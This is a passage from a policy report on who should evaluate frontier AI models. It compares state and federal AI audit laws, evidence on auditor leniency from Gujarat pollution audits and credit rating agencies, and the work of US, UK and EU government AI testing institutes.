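AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or carries out an AI audit covered by the law will have to register from January 1, 2029. To register, auditors must pay a fee and provide specified information. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

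An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. It also bans interests and relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, which might cover an informal understanding about a future job. But an auditor who hopes to join a developer can apply as soon as the audit ends, and that hope may affect what they write in the report.

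An IVO could cite its status in California as evidence of the competence that Illinois requires. But California's deadline for publishing its criteria is the day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so the first Illinois audits may have to start before any IVO exists.

Both states also allow for work done under other rules. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it follows a federal regime that includes independent audits and that the state has designated as at least equivalent. California's agency should, where practicable, accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. California's text does not limit this to American requirements, so an audit for a foreign regulator might count.

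#### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward. The March 2025 version gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Private bodies chosen by the Attorney General would have certified the models. By May, the bill had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise.

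By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to designate the IVOs, and *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, named Fathom as the bill's source. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a later version in which the commission would write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and another for going well beyond them. The final law has no commission and gives the work to an existing agency. An audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

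The first version would have created an approved evaluation in the full sense, since victims' ability to sue would have depended on a private body's certificate. It would also have given developers a very strong reason to find a lenient certifier. The final version weakens that incentive, but it may attract few developers, because they have to pay for an audit they don't need and get evidence that a court can ignore.

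Later laws may create demand for audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two California laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, the choices California makes now about auditor independence will matter more than they would for a voluntary scheme.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. In September it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

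The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two levels of checking. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain an IVO that could see its unredacted records at any time. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were enough to make its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk.

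An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days unless renewed. The IVO's findings would have much more force than METR's, since an official with legal power would have to consider them. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, when a developer's precautions have gaps but there is not yet an emergency.

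The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risk, and its sponsors name Illinois's law as one of its targets. The Illinois audits may never happen if Congress passes the bill before 2028. Otherwise, Illinois's law will be the only one of the three that requires an audit.

### Whether competition makes auditors lenient

Letting developers choose among licensed evaluators gives an evaluator a reason to please them. Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the findings, but a developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and hire a different evaluator the next year. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Credit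 rating agencies have a similar problem when the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings.

Fathom (2026) replies that the government can revoke a licence if an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". This is a serious threat because an evaluator without a licence loses all its clients. Suppose an IVO has four equally valuable clients and will lose one if it reports a problem honestly. Honesty would cost it a quarter of its income, so leniency pays financially only if the chance of getting caught and losing its licence is below 25%.

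The government might struggle to reach that figure. It wants to prevent catastrophes, so it can't wait for several of them to find out which IVO is careless. Even if a lenient IVO raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, the first one would still take 100 years on average. Private regulators are much easier to compare in Clark and Hadfield's example of car accidents, because accidents are common.

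Smaller incidents could give an earlier warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who licenses IVOs would also receive developers' reports of serious incidents and could see whether one IVO's clients had more of them than other IVOs' clients. In California, an IVO's required annual report covers its methods, funding and governance but not what it found at the companies it assessed, so the agency would not learn from it if an IVO had never found a problem.

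A vague standard makes leniency even harder to prove. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO that always sided with its clients could call this professional judgement. With only three or four IVOs, a regulator might also hesitate to close one, since all its clients would need a replacement at once. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. That could expose a general lack of independence, but it is less likely to catch a particular false report by an IVO.

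### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already had licensed private auditors. Plants with a high potential to pollute needed an environmental audit every year, and they chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator certified the auditors and could withdraw certification for false reporting. The old system therefore had the same basic structure as the one Fathom recommends for AI, including the threat of losing certification, which was meant to keep auditors honest.

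The economists took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things together:

- The economists assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received their pay from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- The fee was fixed, at a level that covered the cost of proper measurement. Under the old rules auditors often charged less than this.
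- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so auditors had hidden or missed about seven in eight violations. Their reported readings also clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by poor equipment.

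Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules during the same period also reported more truthfully under the new ones. Removing a few dishonest firms would therefore not have fully fixed the old system.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely pollution varies between plants). The average effect was modest, but most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most, which had the most reason to fear an honest report. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its normal rules.

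Because the plants got all the changes together, the trial can't show exactly how much each change contributed. Copying only the central pool, for example, might not produce the same result.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat shows the risk of relying on a licence alone. California's rules for IVOs let the developer choose its evaluator, as Gujarat's old rules did, and so does the FRONTIER Act, at least according to its sponsors' summary. Gujarat's lesson about fees also applies, because California allows "reasonable market rates", which may not cover a thorough assessment if developers push prices down. An evaluator can also save money by doing less work, even if nobody asks it to lie.

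Random assignment should be possible for AI, but it would be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators. A developer would also have to show unreleased models to an evaluator it didn't choose and might not trust with secrets. It would need a right to refuse an evaluator for a limited set of reasons, such as part-ownership by a competitor. Someone other than the developer would have to judge these refusals, or the developer could keep refusing until it got the evaluator it wanted.

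The repeat checks are the hardest part to apply to frontier AI. An engineer can return to a chimney within days, take another reading cheaply, and compare it with a legal limit. Nobody has a comparable measure of a frontier model's risk, and results can depend heavily on the scoring rule, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a second evaluator got a different result, the regulator would often not know whether the first had been lenient or had used another method.

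Some parts of an AI evaluation are easier to check. A second team could rerun the same questions on a saved copy of the model with the same settings, regrade a sample of its answers, or check whether the documents behind a finding support it. A licensing body could also give evaluators a model with a planted fault and see who finds and reports it. These checks would catch invented results and careless grading, but they would be less useful for checking an Illinois auditor's opinion about whether managers have enough authority over safety.

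Rechecking also works less well when there are few audits. If a lenient auditor falsifies one report in five and the regulator repeats one of its audits each year, the regulator will take five years on average to pick a false one. Gujarat's engineers could check many plants in one season. To get a similar effect, an AI regulator would need to recheck a large share of all audits, and perhaps every audit of the most capable models.

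The Gujarat auditors also knew how to measure smoke, so better incentives to be honest led to accurate readings. AI evaluators may be honest and still miss a dangerous ability because their methods are poor. Changing who pays them won't improve their methods, although it might give them more time and less reason to hide their doubts.

### Who should pay

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Source of the money | Main weakness |
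|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer's budget | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Levy into a pool | The fund | Contributions from all developers | Developers may control the fund or stop contributing |
| Government contract | A government | Taxes or fees | Budget cuts, political pressure and distrust abroad |
| Insurer pays | An insurer | Premiums from developers | Insurers can't cover the largest losses |

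Koivula and Tlaie propose the pool, to which AI companies would contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this share at about $10 million to $50 million for each top company. An independent nonprofit would run the pool, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none works with one developer for too long. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. METR's donors recently committed an amount within that range in six months, so the pool could pay for a good deal of work.

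This design comes closest to the Gujarat rules, and random assignment and repeat checks would be easy to add. Its weak point is the fund's own independence. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to set up the fund and provide the first money. If contributions stay voluntary, a developer that dislikes the fund's choice of evaluator can leave, and the fund may become as wary of offending its members as a paid auditor is of offending a client. A compulsory levy, like the fees American banks pay for their own examinations, would avoid this.

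Under a government contract, the state picks the evaluator and pays it directly. METR already gets a little of its money this way, from the European AI Office. This arrangement prevents developers from taking the work away, but the government still can, and it may want a favourable report on a national champion or a harsh one on a foreign rival. Other states therefore have less reason to accept the result than if several countries had paid for it.

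Insurers have the most direct financial interest in an accurate report, because they pay if the evaluator misses a danger. They have done safety inspections before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. An insurer could offer an AI developer lower premiums for a credible outside assessment. This incentive depends on developers being liable for the harm they cause, so the immunity in the first version of SB 813 would have removed much of the reason to buy insurance.

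An insurer that would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, though, has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, which also produce enough claims for insurers to learn which evaluators are reliable.

For catastrophic risks, a compulsory levy with an independent body choosing the evaluators looks like the best of the four. Illinois already charges large developers a proportional share of the state's cost of administering the law. It could collect the cost of audits in the same way, but it would also have to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, which neither Illinois nor California has done.

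## Credit ratings: an approved route held by three companies

Bond markets have used a model much like developer-pays for about fifty years. A company or government that borrows by selling bonds, called the issuer, usually hires a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. The agency grades the debt from AAA for the safest down to D for debt in default. BBB- and above counts as investment grade, and anything lower is "junk". Many of these grades work as approved evaluations, because financial rules have let banks, brokers and insurers hold a bond, or hold less capital in reserve against it, based on its grade.

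### How the grades got legal force

In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, according to Carrier Management (2013). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, decided whose ratings counted. Its net capital rule requires brokers to keep enough liquid assets to pay what they owe. When brokers add up those assets, they must discount risky bonds more heavily than safe ones, and the SEC wanted to use ratings to tell them apart.

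Anyone could have set up an agency and sold AAA grades, so the SEC accepted grades only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Its staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified because they were already in use nationwide. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) notes that the SEC never defined the term or explained how another agency could qualify, and sums up the approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC had added four more agencies by 2000, but mergers made all four part of Fitch. A newcomer needed national recognition to get the status, but few investors would take notice of an agency that didn't already have it.

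The three companies dominated the business before 1975, so the rule didn't create their position, but it probably made them much harder to replace, especially as other regulators and investors adopted the SEC's list. Google could stop using Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, but an issuer that lost faith in Moody's had few other agencies to turn to for a rating that regulators and investors would accept.

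At the end of 2023, the three companies had 94.15% of all outstanding ratings from recognised agencies, down from 98.8% in 2007 (SEC, 2025). They also earned 91.9% of the agencies' revenue. They had about 92% of the British market by turnover in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, and about 90% of the EU market in 2023, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *CRA Market Share Report* (2024).

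The three companies' share of all American ratings makes the market look slightly more closed than it is. More than three quarters of the ratings are for government bonds, many of them from small local borrowers, and the three rate almost all of them. Without government bonds, their share drops to about 79%. A smaller agency, AM Best, has more ratings of insurance companies than S&P does. So a specialist can get established, but this has taken a long time and happened mostly in smaller parts of the market.

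### How the grades failed before 2008

The failure came in mortgage securities, which banks built roughly like this:

1. A bank bought thousands of home loans and put them in a pool.
2. It sold claims on the pool in slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after losses had wiped out the slices below it.
3. A rating agency used a model to estimate the losses and told the bank how large the top slice could be and still get AAA.
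4. The bank adjusted the loans or the slices until it was satisfied, then paid for the rating.

Banks wanted the AAA slice to be as large as possible because many regulated investors had to buy highly rated debt, or needed less capital when they held it. A bank could show the same deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the most generous ratings, a practice called rating shopping. The agencies it didn't hire usually got little or nothing for their work.

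Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent mistakes, and each has a 20% chance of giving AAA to a slice that doesn't deserve it. If the bank needs only one AAA and can ignore the other ratings, its chance of getting an undeserved one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If it needs AAA from all three, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Three equally skilled agencies can therefore be much worse than one or much better, depending on whether the bank may discard a result. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made a more general version of this argument in 2009. They also showed that the problem is worst for complex securities, because honest agencies disagree more about them and the bank gains more by shopping around.

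Besides choosing between agencies, some issuers worked backwards from the agencies' rating models to find out which loans would just reach the grade they wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is close to training an AI model on the test questions. The pool of loans scores better without becoming safer, because the issuer fills it with loans whose faults the rating model doesn't measure.

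The agencies had strong reasons not to object. By early 2007, ratings of mortgage securities and similar products reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006.

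Bad incentives weren't the only cause. The agencies assumed that house prices would keep rising, as many respected observers did, and used too little data from periods when prices had fallen. Lenders also gave them false information about borrowers. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better in the crisis, although issuers paid for those too. This was probably partly because thousands of companies sell corporate bonds, while a few investment banks brought the agencies a large share of the mortgage deals, so losing one of those banks would have cut an agency's revenue more. Corporate bonds were also simpler, and the agencies had decades of experience with them.

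#### What happened when S&P changed who paid

The effect of who pays for ratings is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong in 2008, but easier to isolate in an earlier change. Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. In the years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

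In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared S&P's and Moody's grades for bonds sold between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, it gave the same bonds lower grades than Moody's did. After S&P started charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or whose issuers were weaker, where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter.

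Using Moody's as the benchmark is a good way to rule out other explanations, such as a change in the economy, because these would have affected both agencies. The study shows that an agency can change its grades when its customer changes, and this happened long before complicated mortgage securities existed. It doesn't show that the higher grades were wrong. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying, since investors like to buy bonds cheaply.

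### What the reforms changed

Congress replaced the informal list with a registration system in 2006. After the crash, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office at the SEC to examine the agencies, made them disclose their methods, and required at least half of each board to be independent. The SEC reported that in the 2023 examinations, its staff found a small agency using a performance measurement system that, in their view, rewarded analysts for speed regardless of quality. The agency later dropped the system. At a medium-sized agency, a review found that an analyst had sat on several rating committees while owning the issuer's securities.

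Two stronger reforms didn't survive. One was to assign rating agencies to issuers at random, which resembles what worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study the idea for mortgage securities and similar products. The SEC's staff concluded in 2012 that it might reduce the conflict of interest but might also fail, because an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could still pay for another. The SEC took it no further. Gujarat's factories had no such option, which suggests that random assignment needs a rule against replacing the assigned report with a more favorable one.

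The other reform was legal liability. Agencies had long argued that their grades were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Dodd-Frank exposed them to the same liability as accountants when their grades appeared in an issuer's official documents. The three large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers use their grades there. SEC rules required those documents to include the grades for some securities, so the market for new ones was about to stop. The SEC then promised not to enforce the requirement, and as of 2024 that promise still stood. Within days, the agencies had escaped part of a law meant to make them more accountable, because the market depended on their grades.

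To limit dependence on any one client, a separate SEC rule bars an agency from issuing or keeping a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Egan-Jones (2026) complained in March that the SEC had refused it a one-time exemption after a client ordered more ratings than expected. It says its conflict of interest is smaller because investors, rather than issuers, pay for most of its work. Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in saying this, but the rule does affect small agencies most. In August the SEC also declined to let it register for two more classes of rating, government and asset-backed securities (Egan-Jones, 2026), so agencies can still be refused recognition.

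The European Union tried harder to bring in competitors. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies has to consider one with no more than 10% of the market, or explain why it didn't choose one, on a form that ESMA provides. *'Big Three' credit rating firms maintain iron grip in Europe* (Jones, 2023) reported that the three still had 92% of the ratings issuers paid for, barely less than before. This isn't very surprising, because filling in a form costs an issuer much less than selling its bonds with a grade from an agency that investors don't know.

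More competition might not have improved the grades. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that in industries where Fitch had gained more of the market, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades that predicted default less well. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined this in 2015 and found no such effect after controlling for lasting differences between industries, which weakens the evidence that competition does harm. But neither study gives much reason to think that adding rivals would by itself fix a system in which the issuer picks the agency.

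### Whether taking ratings out of the rules reduced dependence

Dodd-Frank also told federal bodies to remove from their rules the references to ratings that gave the agencies their legal power. Most have reportedly done so. If the three companies owed their position mainly to federal rules, it should have weakened since, but there is little sign that it has. Market share is only a rough measure of this, because investors could rely on ratings less while still getting them from the same three companies. But other evidence also suggests that their position hasn't weakened much.

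The Federal Reserve itself went back to using ratings in early 2020, when it set up emergency lending to companies and required borrowers to have an investment grade from "major NRSROs". Private contracts also impose many of the requirements that the rules used to impose. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several investment programmes, and similar restrictions affect an estimated total of over $1 trillion in state pension money. A fund manager with such a mandate has to follow it whatever the SEC removes from its rules.

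States regulate insurers, so the federal clean-up mostly didn't affect them. Insurers increasingly use private ratings, which the public can't see. These made up 42% of the securities filings that the state regulators' association reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) from SFA, an industry association. Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use, so this part of the market has competition, but familiar concerns have also arisen. The *ESMA public response annex* (2026) lists an October 2025 Financial Times report that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned that such ratings may be inflated.

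The replacement for a rating can also be worse than the rating. After the crash, the state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed for mortgage securities and paid investment firms to estimate the losses instead. This removed the conflicted evaluator but, more or less by accident, made the standard more lenient, because the new method covered only expected losses and dropped the buffer for unexpected ones. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and bought more of the new risky mortgage securities.

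The European Central Bank kept using ratings to decide which bonds it would accept. It recognised four agencies and generally used the best grade any of them gave. For several years until 2017, only DBRS, a Canadian company and the smallest of the four, rated Portugal as investment grade, so Portugal's access to the bank's bond purchases depended on that one company. DBRS may well have been right, since Portugal recovered. But accepting the best available grade gives the most generous approved agency most of the power.

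### What Europe, China and Russia refused

The three agencies have American roots, though Fitch has headquarters in both New York and London. Some foreign governments have objected to a particular rating, others to the lack of local supervision or to foreign ownership.

#### Europe wanted its own supervisor

European politicians were furious when the agencies downgraded Greece, Portugal and others during the euro crisis. Some wanted a European agency, but the EU never created one and instead made the American companies work through European subsidiaries that ESMA registers, inspects and can fine. A subsidiary can endorse a rating from a sister company abroad if the rules there are as strict as the EU's.

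ESMA does use its powers. In July 2026 it fined Moody's German subsidiary €2,145,000 for failing to give it complete, accurate and up-to-date data (ESMA, 2026). The fine was less than 0.1% of the $2.9 billion Moody's earned from ratings in 2023, so it can't have mattered much financially. But Europe still has the valuable right to see an American evaluator's records without asking the US government, and it has accepted both the ratings and the American ownership on those terms.

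#### China built an agency, then had to suspend it

China allowed foreign agencies to own only minority stakes in firms that rated bonds on its domestic market. It also had an agency it could put forward abroad, a private firm called Dagong, founded in 1994. Dagong published its first country ratings in 2010 and graded China above the United States. The SEC turned down its application for recognition that year because it wasn't satisfied that a company based in China could give American examiners its records. Dagong did register in the EU, through a subsidiary in Milan, but ESMA's 2024 list no longer includes it.

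Dagong had more serious trouble at home. In August 2018 Chinese regulators suspended much of its business for a year after finding that it had sold expensive consulting services to companies it was rating. The same conflict of interest helped discredit Enron's auditor. National ownership had protected China from American influence over its ratings, but not from the influence of Chinese issuers. A state-owned company took control of Dagong in 2019.

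By then China was opening the market to attract foreign investors, who didn't trust domestic ratings because nearly every issuer got a high one. It licensed a wholly owned S&P subsidiary in January 2019 and a Fitch one in May 2020. Both subsidiaries answer to Chinese regulators, so China let in American owners and methods but kept control over who may issue ratings. S&P's subsidiary rates bonds on a separate Chinese scale, so its AAA doesn't mean the same thing as a global AAA from S&P.

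Beijing also rejected particular grades. Its finance ministry called S&P's September 2017 downgrade of China a wrong decision, and a month later it sold $2 billion of dollar bonds without a rating. Investors bought them eagerly, but few Chinese companies could sell dollar bonds unrated. The property developer Evergrande, for example, paid the three agencies for grades when it sold dollar bonds abroad.

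#### Russia lost the grades it still wanted

S&P and Moody's cut Russia's credit rating to junk in early 2015, after Western sanctions and a fall in the oil price. That year Russia passed a law that put rating agencies under its central bank and barred those registered in Russia from withdrawing a rating on a foreign government's orders. A new agency, ACRA, opened with 27 Russian shareholders, none of which could own more than a small stake. Russian rules gradually came to rely on ACRA and other domestic agencies. The three international agencies gave up their domestic ratings but continued to rate Russian companies for foreign investors, and the companies continued to pay them.

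This lasted until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The EU banned agencies from rating Russia or its companies, and all three withdrew their ratings. ACRA could keep the domestic market running but not persuade foreigners to lend.

| State | What it refused | What it accepted | What its borrowers still bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | Relying on American supervision | The grades and the foreign owners | Grades from the three agencies' European subsidiaries |
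| China | Foreign control until 2019, and some grades of its own debt | Foreign-owned agencies with a Chinese licence | Global grades for most dollar bonds |
| Russia | Foreign agencies' grades in its own rules | Domestic agencies under its central bank | Global grades, until the agencies withdrew them in 2022 |
| United States | Dagong, because it couldn't examine it | Foreign agencies that it can examine | Little or nothing from Dagong |

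In all of these cases the state chose which grades its own rules would use, but it had no control over which grades foreign lenders trusted. Borrowers paid for an American grade when they wanted money from people who trusted American grades, and they could do so without their government agreeing that the agency was neutral.

### What this suggests for evaluating AI

The same could happen with AI models. A Chinese developer that wants European or American customers might pay for an evaluation those customers trust, even if Beijing refuses to recognise it, and an American developer might do the same to win Chinese customers. This would work best for released models and for customers who can choose not to buy. It is less promising for unreleased models, because a rating agency mostly needs financial information, while an evaluator may need to see abilities that a government treats as military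 secrets and won't let the developer show to foreigners. Russia's experience should also worry any government that plans to rely on a foreign evaluator, since a third government can cut off the service.

A rule about discarded results seems more urgent than deciding how many evaluators to approve. If a developer can approach three evaluators and show the regulator only the best report, approving more evaluators weakens the system. California and Illinois both let developers choose, so they would need to require developers to disclose every evaluator they approached and every result they received. The SEC's 10% limit on revenue from a single client would be harder to copy, because an evaluator would need at least 11 clients of equal size to comply, and there aren't 11 frontier developers. METR avoids this problem by not charging developers, and a central pool would avoid it too.

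Before governments give one evaluator's approval legal force, they should also consider how they would manage without that evaluator. The SEC backed down in 2010 because the market would have stopped without the three agencies' grades. If a law allowed developers to release models only with one company's approval, that company could threaten to stop releases in much the same way by refusing to do evaluations. This is another reason to approve a second evaluator with enough staff to take on the first one's clients.

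Even with these rules, AI evaluators would lack a check that rating agencies have. A bond either pays or defaults, and agencies have to publish the history of their grades, so anyone can count how often AAA bonds failed. One default proves little, but the record covers thousands of bonds. It also shows when grades were too harsh, because issuers can still sell junk bonds and investors see how many of them pay. But if an evaluator stops the release of an AI model, nobody sees whether the model would have caused an accident. And if the feared accident was unlikely in any one year, approving a model and seeing nothing go wrong is only weak evidence that the model was safe.

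The record of how rated securities performed didn't protect investors in 2008, because mortgage securities were too new to have much of one. Afterwards, it made the agencies' failure undeniable and gave Congress figures to act on. Without such a record, an AI regulator would have to rely mostly on repeat tests and planted faults to catch a lenient evaluator.

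## Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Europe

If a state doubts private evaluators, it can test models itself. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this in November 2023, and the European Union later gave the job to the European Commission's AI Office. The three bodies' powers differ considerably.

| | US institute | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
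|---|---|---|---|
| Why developers give access | They agreed to | They agreed to, and Washington allows it | The law can require it |
| When it usually sees a model | Before and after release | Before release | After the model reaches the European market |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department, which used export controls to do so in June 2026 | Nobody at the institute | The Commission, within the EU |
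| Main weakness | Political control and a small budget | No right to the models | Little use against a model that never comes to Europe |

### What a government can do that a company cannot

An evaluator can't judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon without knowing which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, test its model Claude in a top-secret setting. A private firm can employ people with security clearances, but the government decides what they may see and share.

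The US institute can also draw on this knowledge. According to CAISI, its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, specialists from across the government can take part, and developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Classified knowledge makes a government evaluator more competent, but it also makes the results harder for other governments to accept because they can't check the evidence.

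Taxpayers fund government institutes, so developers have no fees to withhold, but the institutes depend on a government with political aims of its own.

Governments can also compel developers to act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make developers report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Even under Biden, developers only had to report results, and the institute had to ask for the models.

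### The American institute since 2023

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. Both agreements were memorandums without legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

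The change of president nearly ended the US AI Safety Institute. A White House memo in January 2025 suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, mostly recent hires, who made up virtually all of the institute's staff. The administration later clarified that this was not an order. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute should be kept because measuring catastrophic risks is obviously a government function and the government would otherwise have to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* relays a Wired report that staff were told to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated.

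In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with companies.

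Two of CAISI's new tasks matter more for whether other states would accept its results. Lutnick asked it to look for malign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and it has since tested Chinese models. He also told it to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A European regulator would therefore have reason to be careful with CAISI's reports, even if its staff test models fairly.

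#### The agreements with developers

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit Trump's AI policy. It described the five companies as every major American frontier developer, though Meta was not among them. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

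These agreements are still voluntary, and little about them is public. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new ones, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but didn't publish it or disclose what it measures or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

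CAISI has good reasons to keep test questions and attack details secret, but it could still say which abilities it tests, how much time it gets and what result would worry it. Other governments can hardly accept a result from a test they know nothing about.

#### Who controls the staff

The administration has also changed CAISI's leaders several times. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials reportedly disliked his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. He had removed his financial conflict by giving up Anthropic shares, so the decision seems to have had more to do with politics than with independence from industry.

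His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By October the administration had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent agency was filling in.

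Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. CAISI had reportedly tested Anthropic's newest model days before the Commerce Department blocked it in June, but according to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers. An evaluator inside the White House would at least be present when such decisions are made, but foreign governments would find it harder to tell its findings from the president's policy.

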